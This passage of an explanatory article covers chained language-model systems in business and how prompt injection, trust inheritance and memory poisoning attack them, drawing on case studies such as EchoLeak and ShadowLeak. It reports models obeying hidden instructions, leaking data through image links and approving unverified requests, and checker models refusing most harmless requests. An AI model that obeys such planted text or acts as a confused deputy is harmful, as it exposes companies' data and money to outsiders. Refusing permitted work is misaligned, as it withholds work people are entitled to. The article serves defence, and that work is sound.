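# Chained-model systems in companies: document summarising, customer queries and code review, and how they can be attacked

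## What is a chained-model system, and why do companies build one?

A chained-model system, or chain, is software in which the output of one call to a language model becomes input to another. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues a text. One call might shorten a supplier's contract to a page, a second might compare that page with the company's purchasing rules, and a third might draft the memo that a manager signs. Each step is called a stage and has its own inputs, instructions and permissions. A hand-off is the transfer of text or data from one stage to the next.

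Companies use chains for office documents, customer service and software development, among other things. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build AI agents and found that 59% of the systems in production or pilot coordinated more than one model. This figure is only a rough guide to how common chains are, because a chain can call the same model at every stage, a system can contain several models that never exchange text, and the respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events.

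### What a model receives

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) as its input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, any document the system has fetched and the model's own working notes. Tags mark the source of each part. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats.

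A model by itself only produces text. A tool is a function, such as a database lookup or a refund, that the developer describes to the model in advance. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, ordinary code around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Many tools need a secret, meaning a password, key or access token that lets software act on another system. The surrounding code can hold the secret without passing it to the model, but the model's output still determines when the code uses it.

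In a chained-model system, the second model receives text that no person wrote and that often no person has read. It also receives less information than the first model had, because the first model must compress its input into a message. If the summary of a contract leaves out a penalty clause, the analysis stage works as though the contract had none.

### The patterns

Most of the current vocabulary comes from *Building effective agents*, an article Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for Anthropic in December 2024. It distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of the model calls, from agents, in which the model chooses the next step and tool. A workflow can use an agent within a stage.

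The simplest workflow is sequential chaining. A developer splits a task into fixed steps, and each model call works on the output of the one before. Ordinary code can check the output between steps, for example by stopping an outline that lacks a required heading before the next call turns it into a document. In routing, a first call sorts the input into a category, which determines the instructions, model and tools used next. Parallel workers run at the same time, and code combines their results. They may take different parts of a job, or they may all do the same job and vote, as when several prompts look for security flaws in the same code. A checking step adds a second call that judges the output of the first and can send it back with comments, repeatedly if necessary. An orchestrator is a central model that divides up the task as it goes and hands the pieces to workers.

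The software developer Simon Willison called Anthropic's *Building effective agents* the clearest practical guide to combining model calls that he had seen, in a blog post of the same name. *Agentic patterns*, in the internet company Cloudflare's developer documentation, reuses its patterns, credits Anthropic and adds code samples. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* reported that sequential, parallel and checking workflows covered the vast majority of production uses. Its first advice was to try the whole job as a single model call.

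### Three business designs

The table sets out three common designs in simplified form. Real systems merge some stages and add others.

| Design | Stage | Reads | Produces | May do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise, analyse, report | Summarise | Contracts, emails, invoices and web pages, many from outsiders | A summary or a set of extracted fields | Open files in a folder or mailbox |
| | Analyse | The summaries and the company's own records | Findings, figures, a recommendation | Query internal databases |
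| | Report | The findings | A memo, chart or dashboard | Save, email or post the report |
| Customer queries | Classify | The customer's message and the earlier conversation | A label such as "refund" or "technical fault" | Choose the next instructions, model and tools |
| | Answer | The message, account and order records, help articles | A draft reply, sometimes with a requested action | Look up records, issue a refund, update a ticket |
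| | Check | The draft, the company's rules, sometimes the message | A pass, a rejection or a correction | Release the reply, return it or pass it to an employee |
| Code review and deployment | Review | The changed code, its description, comments and nearby files | Comments on the change | Post the comments |
| | Decide | The comments of one or more reviewing calls, test results | A verdict | Ask for changes; in some set-ups, approve |
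| | Deploy | The approved code | A released version | Publish packages and update servers, using secrets |

The document design is the simplest form of sequential chaining. Staff at Rakuten India, part of the Japanese online retailer, built a sequential chain that starts from an employee's question instead of documents. One stage turns the question into a database query, a second analyses the result and draws charts, a third writes the answer, and two more suggest follow-up questions and prepare chart settings for the screen.

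A customer service system combines routing with a checking step. First, a model called an intent classifier decides what kind of request a customer has made and where it goes next. The answer stage then handles the request, and it has the most authority because it can issue refunds and change accounts. The last stage is a checking model, which judges another model's input or output before the system passes it on. A developer can let the answer stage act immediately or hold its action until the check is complete.

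In the code-review design, the chain starts with a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main version. Several model calls may review the change in parallel, each looking for one kind of fault, before another call assesses their comments. Deployment is mostly handled by a build pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test, package and release code. These jobs are usually ordinary code, so the final stage can act on a model's verdict without containing a model itself. Anthropic regards human review as still crucial here, because automated tests check whether code works but not whether it suits the wider system.

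### Why companies use several models

The most direct reason to use several models is cost. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a white paper for business customers, recommends the most capable model for complex financial analysis and a lighter, cheaper one for thousands of routine support tickets. This is a vendor's advice, but Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that worked this way, sending simple subtasks to small models and hard reasoning to powerful ones. Other teams needed specialised models, such as a speech model alongside a text model, or a chemistry model alongside a general one. Some kept an old model running beside a newer one because their prompts and tests fitted the old model so closely that switching broke the workflow.

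Splitting a job into several model calls can make it finish sooner if the calls run in parallel, but in a sequential chain each call has to wait for the one before it. Many companies can accept this delay, as 66% of the deployed systems in the same survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Splitting the work also lets different engineers maintain different stages without affecting each other's prompts.

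The claim that chains are more accurate is harder to assess. One direct business measurement comes from the builders of the Rakuten system. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 tests run on their five-stage pipeline and on a single agent with the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same database tools. The pipeline passed 95.3% of the tests and the single agent 72.7%. The gap was small on simple totals (98.5% against 93.8%) but large on conversations of several turns (84% against 36%). The pipeline took 23.8 seconds a question against the single agent's 15.2, and cost about $0.08 a question against $0.03.

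The comparison favours the pipeline in one respect, because forty of the tests were hostile inputs and only the pipeline had a filter that stops known bad patterns before they reach a model. Without those forty tests, the pipeline still leads by a wide margin, 94.6% to 75.8%. The hostile tests matter more to the paper's claim that the pipeline running Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, beat GPT-4.1 working alone by 79.7% to 72.7%. That lead amounts to 21 tests, and the single agent failed 19 of the forty hostile ones. If the Llama pipeline blocked all forty, it led by only two tests on the business questions.

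It is also unclear how much the number of stages mattered. When the team removed either the analysis stage or the report-writing stage, the pass rate stayed at 95.3% and only the graded quality of the answers fell. The higher pass rate probably came from giving the query-writing step its own focused instructions.

The pipeline used three times as many tokens as its rival, and critics of such comparisons usually object to this kind of imbalance. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of communicating models had beaten a single model's one attempt, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single model could generate several answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave the single agent and the groups equal amounts of reasoning, and tested three model families and five multi-agent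 layouts. The single agent matched or beat the groups unless something impaired its use of a long input.

Whether several agents do better than one depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Groups of agents did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning, where each step constrains the next. Adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, which suggests that work will need splitting less often as models get stronger. Very long tasks may be an exception. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by handling each step separately.

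The test closest to ordinary back-office work is small. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) ran 40 invented sales-tax cases, five times each, through systems that divided the same work among different numbers of workers. Moderate division scored highest, at 83.0%, compared with 72.0% for one worker and 77.0% for five narrow ones. A single agent with a matching token budget scored 6.5 points below the leading configuration in that comparison, a difference that could be chance. When Santos inserted one false but correctly formatted record into the process, every system did worse, and those that divided the work most finely lost the most.

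### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions even though its author had no right to instruct it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the system, as when a customer types a message that leads a shop's support model to ignore its refund limit. Indirect prompt injection is hidden or placed in content that the model reads as part of its work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's model approves it for interview.

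Two older security terms help explain the risks of chained-model systems. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one, such as where a stranger's email enters an insurer's model that can open policy records. A confused deputy is a component that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a support model with permission to issue refunds might pay one to a customer who is not entitled to it.

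SQL injection exploited a similar weakness in database software. Text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command to the database. Developers largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives everything as one sequence and only predicts the next token. David C, who calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", argues that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

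The tags that mark each part of the sequence only partly help a model tell the sources apart. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of several models, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then tried text written in the style of one source but tagged as another, the classifiers' output mostly matched the style. This confusion also affected behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Most of the models tested ignored ordinary injections nearly every time, but Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on familiar attacks, which helps less against an unfamiliar one.

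Larger models have not clearly solved the problem of separating instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no stronger separation in the bigger or better models of its day, though it acknowledged that its test used an imperfect proxy for the distinction. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself so that it represents the same word differently depending on whether it arrives as an instruction or as data. Separation and resistance to attacks on standard tests both improved substantially, but neither is guaranteed.

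A chain can lose even the tag when one stage rewrites text for the next. If the first stage summarises a stranger's email, the next stage may receive the stranger's request as the company's own text, unless the developer has kept a record of the text's provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have written it.

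## How does each added stage widen the attack surface?

A chain's attack surface consists of every point where an outsider can influence the chain or take data out of it. A new stage can widen this surface in four ways. It may read text from a new outside source. It adds a hand-off, which the receiving stage usually accepts without checking. It often needs its own permission, such as access to a database. It may also create a way for data to leave, for example by sending emails or requesting web pages.

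### Counting what one stage adds

Suppose a company has a two-stage chain for messages from suppliers. The first stage opens and summarises messages in a shared mailbox. The second turns the summaries into a daily note and saves it in an internal folder. The company then adds a stage between them that looks up each supplier on the web and in the payment records so that the note can flag changes.

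| | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of outside text | 1 (supplier emails) | 2 (supplier emails, web pages) |
| Hand-offs | 1 | 2 |
| Permissions | 2 (open messages, save the note) | 4 (also fetch web pages, query payment records) |
| Ways out for data | 0 | 1 (web requests) |

A web request counts as a way out because its address can contain data, which the owner of the website can then read.

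The totals understate the change because any source can affect every permission from the stage where it enters onwards. In the two-stage chain, a supplier's email could influence two permissions. In the longer chain, it could influence all four, and a web page, which enters halfway, could influence three. The company must now consider seven combinations of source and permission instead of two.

The new channel to the outside matters most here. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites three conditions that Simon Willison identified for data theft from a language-model system: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a means of communicating with the outside. The original chain met the first two, since strangers could write to a mailbox that also held other suppliers' messages, and the added stage met the third.

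Some stages add much less. A stage that only shortens the daily note for a phone screen adds a hand-off but nothing else on the list. Splitting a job can even reduce the risk if the stage that reads strangers' emails no longer needs access to payment records.

### How a hand-off changes the standing of text

Suppose a supplier writes that the finance department has approved a change to its bank details. The first stage summarises this as "bank details changed, approved by finance", which reads like a colleague's note. Nothing in that summary shows the next stage that the claim of approval came only from the supplier.

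Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, uses the term trust inheritance for when a later component accepts an earlier one's output without an independent check. Text can gain authority as it moves through the system without anyone deciding to grant it. If the later component has more permissions, the result is a confused deputy. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a compromised agent with few privileges that sends a forged message to a more privileged agent, which acts on it.

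A claim's provenance can disappear without any attacker. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) wrote 40 requests that are acceptable only with confirmed authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a data dashboard. Each came with a note claiming that the action was authorised, and eleven models acting as checkers approved or refused the requests. One version of the note attributed the claim to another agent and marked it as unverified, while the other stated only that the action was authorised. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the requests with the first version and 60% with the second. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 9% and 98%, and for GPT-4o-mini 48% and nearly 100%. Several of the smaller models approved most requests even with the warning, so their approval rates had less room to rise.

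Hu also measured how often ordinary processing removes such a warning. Between 10% and 13% of summaries dropped it and stated the authorisation as fact. Compressing a note for storage in an agent's memory removed the warning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In a full sequence of summariser, memory step and checking model, approval of the risky requests rose from 5% or less to between 57% and 81%. However, the warning was a crude safeguard, because with it in place the checking models also refused between 47% and 100% of harmless requests. After the hand-offs, they refused none of the harmless requests.

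A more careful summariser helped only a little. It kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, but two checking models still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. In Hu's examples, the authorisation appears in the summary's main clause and the caveat comes at the end. Naming the source of a claim also worked less well than stating whether anyone had checked it. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of requests when the note recorded only that the requester had reported the authorisation, compared with 16% when the claim was marked as unverified. A useful provenance record therefore needs to show both who made a claim and whether anyone has confirmed it. Most of the models in these tests were small, and larger ones may handle such notes better.

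*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that unsupported claims other than authorisations also changed as they passed between agents, and that attaching a record of each claim's source and support reduced the changes.

### Text that changes after a check

A later stage can also undo an earlier check. A filter may find nothing suspicious in an encoded message, but then a later stage decodes it and nothing checks the result. The same can happen when software extracts text from an image or transcribes a recording.

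Schwarz's study collects 41 patterns of this general kind in seven classes: disguised text, content that crosses from images or sound into text, structure that a model treats as an instruction, instructions that persist in memory, weaknesses in the surrounding software, persuasive framing, and effects on agents that can take actions. In August and September 2025, Schwarz tested most of the patterns on chat models from the DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. Each test used text only and no tools, and ran 50 or 100 times per model in fresh sessions.

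In one test, the models had to decode a sentence and do nothing more, and they nearly always decoded it correctly. Under one description of the task, they also went beyond decoding in 8% to 35% of trials, depending on the model. Under another description, with the same encoded sentence, they did so in none of 300 trials. Each stage in a chain has its own instructions, so text that one stage handled safely may have a different effect on the next.

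The study is weaker evidence about chains than its title suggests. Schwarz measured single models. Where a pattern involved an earlier component, such as software that reads text from images, the test supplied text that the component might have produced. Nine of the 41 patterns are conceptual and have no measurements, including the passing of unverified trust between components.

### The seven phases of an attack

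Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection is now often the first step of an attack closer to malware, which they call promptware. They divide such an attack into seven phases. The last column of the table shows how these phases apply to a chain.

| Phase | What the attacker achieves | What a new stage may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters a model's input | A new source of outside text |
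| Privilege escalation | The model does what its training or instructions forbid | A model that resists less well |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what files, tools and data it can reach | More files, tools and data |
| Persistence | The hostile text survives for later sessions | A memory or database that later runs read |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions | Regular access to outside content |
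| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other models, users or applications | A hand-off |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or runs code | A permission or a way out for data |

An attack can skip some phases, such as reconnaissance when the attacker already knows the target, but command and control depends on persistence. Brodt and colleagues consider lateral movement between applications particularly likely when the applications form a chain.

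They applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. By their count, 22 went through at least four phases and none through more than five. Lateral movement occurred in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the 21 since then. The cases are a selection of prominent ones, and many were demonstrations by researchers, so the increase is better evidence of what attackers could do than of how often they do it. Most of the targets were single products, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and few were business chains of the kind described here.

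### Adding entry points and multiplying filters

Extra stages raise the chance of a compromise when they add entry points. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain has three independent entry points and an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, almost three times the risk from a single entry point.

Adding stages can also make a chain safer when an attack enters at the start and must survive every stage. Suppose the attack has chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of surviving three stages. If the stages fail independently, it succeeds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. A fourth stage that stopped half of the remaining attacks would reduce this to 6%.

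The calculation assumes that every attack enters at the first stage. Under that assumption, the third stage appears to be a clear improvement, since the attack would have succeeded 30% of the time with only the first two. But if the third stage also reads web pages, an attacker can put the hostile text on a page, so that it has to get past only that stage. The attack then succeeds 40% of the time, more often than it would have before the company added the third stage.

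The calculation also assumes that the stages fail independently. If every attack that gets past the third stage also gets past the other two, the success rate is 40%, which is the maximum because only 40% of attacks get past the third stage. If at least one stage stops each attack, none succeed. A company that has tested its three stages separately therefore knows only that the combined success rate is between 0% and 40%.

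### Why stages built on one model fail together

Two stages that run the same model have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they have the same weaknesses. Text that one copy mistakes for an instruction will often mislead the second copy too, unless the second has different enough instructions or information.

Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one set of tests. In a larger set covering 349 models, sharing a developer or basic architecture was associated with agreement about seven or eight percentage points higher. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so upgrading every stage to a stronger model may make the stages less independent. The tests used ordinary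 questions with no attacker, so applying these findings to prompt injection is an inference.

Schwarz's results suggest that building a chain from different developers' models would help against some attacks and do almost nothing against others. One pattern of disguised text drew a concrete harmful plan or piece of code from the DeepSeek model in 79% of trials, from GPT-4o in 35% and from Gemini in 2%. When instructions were placed in the fields of a data structure, all three models failed at least 99% of the time.

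### When more stages do filter attacks out

The best evidence that attacks fail partway through a chain comes from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send a message its user had not requested. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed about 460,000 submissions. Defences detected almost 50% of them. Another 47% passed the defences but did not lead the assistant to use a tool. About 1% produced an email with the wrong content or recipient, and only 0.72% succeeded completely. Most of the remainder never reached the assistant's model.

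These hurdles applied to a single assistant, so the figures do not show what a series of models would stop. Even a low success rate can leave a system exposed. The 0.72% amounts to more than 3,000 successful attacks. If each message from one attacker had that chance of success, independently of the others, a hundred messages would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and may repeat the same mistake.

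*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) tested a chain of three models. Each model judged whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in a recall vote, then passed its position and reasons to the next. All three had the same official evidence, but only the first also saw ten slanted comments from social media. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first model's position by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, which is 54% less than the first. When all three models saw the comments, more of the shift remained.

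Hu's chain made the problem worse, while the chain in the recall experiment reduced it, probably because the later models had access to different information. Hu's checking models had only the rewritten note, so they could not detect that the authorisation was unconfirmed. The models in the recall experiment could return to the official evidence, and often did so when their reading of it conflicted with the position passed to them. An extra stage is therefore more likely to filter out an attack if it has information that the attacker did not supply.

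In the recall experiment, which also bears on shared failure, a model repeated the position it received 76% of the time when the sender was the same model and 53% when it was a different one. But Hsu and colleagues detected no difference in how much mixed and single-model chains reduced the overall shift. They tested only slanted opinions, and no attacker adapted the comments to survive several rounds of review.

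The attack surface also depends on what each stage can pass on. When the models forwarded only a position and a confidence level, the later models' average drift from their own reading of the evidence fell from 0.097 to 0.021. When they forwarded only the written reasons, it fell to 0.067. Most of the influence came through free text. The reasons rarely repeated the comments' claims, so a person reading the hand-offs would probably have missed the manipulation.

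Limiting a stage's output to a few fixed labels takes this restriction further. If ordinary code accepts only "refund", "delivery", "technical fault" or "other", an attacker can influence which label comes out but cannot pass a sentence through it. Influencing the label may still help the attacker, because "refund" might send the message to a stage that can pay out money. The restriction also fails if the original text reaches the next stage by another route, as in the usual customer-query design, where the answer stage receives both the label and the customer's full message.

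## What can a hostile document do to a summarise, analyse and report chain?

The summary passed to the analysis stage and the findings passed to the report stage are usually ordinary prose rather than fixed labels, so a hostile passage in one supplier's file can influence every later stage. The report may omit a warning or contain an altered figure or a planted link. Private material may also leave the company through the output.

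### One supplier's contract, stage by stage

Suppose a packaging supplier offers a company a contract at £40,000 a quarter, with a clause that lets the supplier raise the price by 20% after a year. Someone has added a hostile passage to the contract file in text that a human reader cannot see.

The chain's software first extracts all the text, visible or not. It often splits the text into passages and stores them in a search index. The chain later retrieves the passages closest to a question, so a hostile passage that resembles a likely question is more likely to be retrieved. An employee who opens the file sees a normal contract, so nobody would notice anything at this point.

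The summary stage might then leave out the price-rise clause, or give the price as £40,000 a year. This is usually the last stage that reads the contract. An employee would have to compare the summary with the contract to find the error, and the company built the chain to avoid that work.

The analysis stage compares the summary with the company's own records. If the company now pays £90,000 a year for packaging, the false price makes the new contract look £50,000 cheaper, when it would really cost £70,000 more. The subtraction is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. An experienced buyer might question such a low price, but is less likely to notice that a clause has been left out. The analysis stage can also query private data, such as payment records and other suppliers' terms. If the hostile instruction is carried into the summary, this stage might copy those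 terms into its findings.

The report stage puts the result into the company's usual format, where a planted link looks like one that a colleague chose. When the report is distributed, a false claim about savings reaches managers who have never seen the contract. If the report contains other suppliers' prices, they leak if the chain emails it to the wrong person or the program that displays it sends them to an outside website. The company's mail logs or network monitoring might record the leak, but only if the data passes through the company's own systems.

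### When the summary is wrong

The best-known demonstrations of altered output used email summaries. In July 2025, Mozilla's 0din programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosed that Google's Gemini would follow instructions hidden in an email when a user asked for a summary (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw that could have been exploited*). The summary could then show a phishing message inside Google's own interface. Google replied that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links (Android Authority, *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked*, 2025), and that it had not seen attackers use the technique (Android Central, *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*).

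Microsoft's Copilot had a similar fault in 2026. The security company Permiso found that text appended to an email could make Copilot add a believable security alert to its summary. Copilot behaved differently in Outlook's summary feature, the Copilot side panel and Teams, so a company cannot assume that a test result from one applies to the others. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) links the finding to CVE-2026-26133, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. A March 2026 assessment in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists no exploitation.

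In eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti says the false warning became much more convincing once it appeared in the assistant's interface. He thinks people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but do not extend that distrust to summaries. This is his impression, not a measurement, but it is relevant to whether readers would notice a planted link in a report.

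Two further Copilot faults from 2026 are labelled "tampering". STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the first with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality, meaning that an attacker could alter information but not read it. The second, in STAR Labs' *Outlook Copilot* (2026), has a low impact on integrity and a high one on confidentiality, so a single fault can both alter and expose information. Microsoft fixed both and lists neither as exploited.

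Criminals have started to try this kind of attack. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. In one example, similar to the packaging contract, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to add an urgent task changing a supplier's payment details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and reports no case of a diverted payment.

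Other phishing emails carry long stretches of harmless hidden text, apparently to make AI-based mail filters classify the message as safe. Luke Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security told IT Brew (*Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*) that he had observed a few dozen cases in one week but had not seen the trick work.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of private material leaking through the output is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. It answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of that material by sending the employee a single email.

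*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information. The attacker's email read like normal business correspondence and needed no malicious attachment. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email and internal company data into the same input. The model then followed the email's hidden instructions, picked out sensitive details and put them into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically contacted that address to load an image, which sent the details to the attacker.

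Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, although they did have to use Copilot. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, and at most the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Three protections failed:

- A classifier meant to detect prompt injection let the email through, because its wording resembled a request to a human reader.
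- A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing one.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere.

Only the classifier had to interpret the text. The other two were fixed rules in ordinary software, and they failed because they had gaps.

Aim Security reported the fault to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had started fixing it by April and deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The fault became public on 11 June 2025. Public accounts describe the changes only in part. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from content that comes from outside, and Microsoft reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts.

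The fault let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, according to Microsoft's description, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. GCVE's copy of the entry marks it as affecting only a hosted service. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records both scores and adds that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

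EchoLeak therefore proved that the attack worked on a widely used product, but there is no evidence that any customer lost data. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, where "real-world" refers to the product, not to a victim. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot fault, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email led the assistant to collect inbox data and place it in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that fault in July 2024.

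A document chain can have the same weakness even if it only saves reports to an internal folder. The two-stage supplier chain in the previous section had no way to send data out, but this holds only if the program that displays its notes loads nothing from outside. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. A chain that assesses suppliers cannot fully adopt that rule, because its purpose is to compare outsiders' documents with the company's records.

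### Later leaks

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature works much like a document chain. It gathers material from several sources and writes a report, and users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a fault called ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make Deep Research search the inbox for sensitive data and send that data to an attacker's website. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it. Researchers reported the fault in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

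In 2026 the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot, which it named SearchLeak. The employee had to click a link once. The attacker could then extract emails, security codes, calendar entries and stored files, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reported that Microsoft patched its servers in early June, before the public disclosure on 15 June. The EchoLeak fix had closed one attack path a year earlier, but Copilot still had broad access to company data and still accepted text from outsiders.

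### When the chain stores what it has read

In EchoLeak, the hostile email stayed in the mailbox until a question caused the system to retrieve it. Storing summaries makes such a delay harder to detect. If the packaging company files its false summary in a search index, next year's price review may retrieve it as the company's own record, with no indication of where it came from. Deleting the supplier's original file will not remove the summary, and several reports may use it before anyone goes back to the contract. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes earlier research in which attackers placed entries in a knowledge base and a later query retrieved them. The effect lasts until the entries are removed.

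An assistant's memory creates a similar risk, because it stores facts and preferences from one session and adds them to the model's input in later ones. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could plant a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The test used six models and 700 pairs of documents and false memories. When the models managed their own memory, they stored between 64% and nearly 100% of the false preferences and beliefs, and between 6.5% and 97% of the false memories designed to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the smallest share of both kinds.

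The planted memories mostly stayed unused until they became relevant. For each new conversation, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. It retrieved 90% to 98% of the planted ones when the user's question concerned a related subject, and 3% to 18% otherwise. The full attack, from document to later behaviour, succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversations on a related subject and in 3% to 66% of tasks where an agent had to act. A false memory about a supplier could therefore go unnoticed through months of unrelated work and then influence a decision about that supplier.

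Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to plant the memory 25 times in each of three live assistants, and succeeded 22 to 24 times with each. They had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so this result shows that such attacks also work on real products, but not how often a new one would succeed. Instructing the models not to save memories from documents protected some better than others. With a simple version of this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false preferences and beliefs, while GPT-5.4 still stored 97%.

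How long the effect lasts depends on the memory software. In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an agent using one of five memory systems read one hostile passage and then continued with ordinary tasks. Four systems stored some form of the passage at least 97% of the time, and the fifth, Mem0, did so 61% of the time. How often the systems retrieved it varied much more, from 33% to 90% of later tasks. Graphiti often kept the original text but gave the agent only facts extracted from it, which could leave out the hostile part.

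With the basic version of the passage, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks. When Yang and colleagues used a model to adapt the passage to each memory system, the range rose to between 9% and 46%. In a harder test, where the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the range fell to between 0% and about 5%. But a low rate per task can still add up over long use. With the Memora system, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of these runs.

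An agent that acted on the hostile text also generated a new record of the session containing a copy of the text, which the memory system then stored. With the adapted passages, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved hostile text got at least some of it from these later entries, so removing the first entry may not be enough. However, both experiments tested assistants and agents rather than report chains, in which an employee may be able to correct a summary before the chain stores it.

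Outsiders already try to influence assistants' memories, mostly for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic. The links were typically behind website buttons that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, not criminal groups.

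Microsoft counted attempts, and found that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The route also differs from that of a hostile document, because the user submits the request by clicking. The aim could still matter to a purchasing department. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog, and weeks later the director's assistant strongly recommends a cloud supplier.

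### Failures without an attacker

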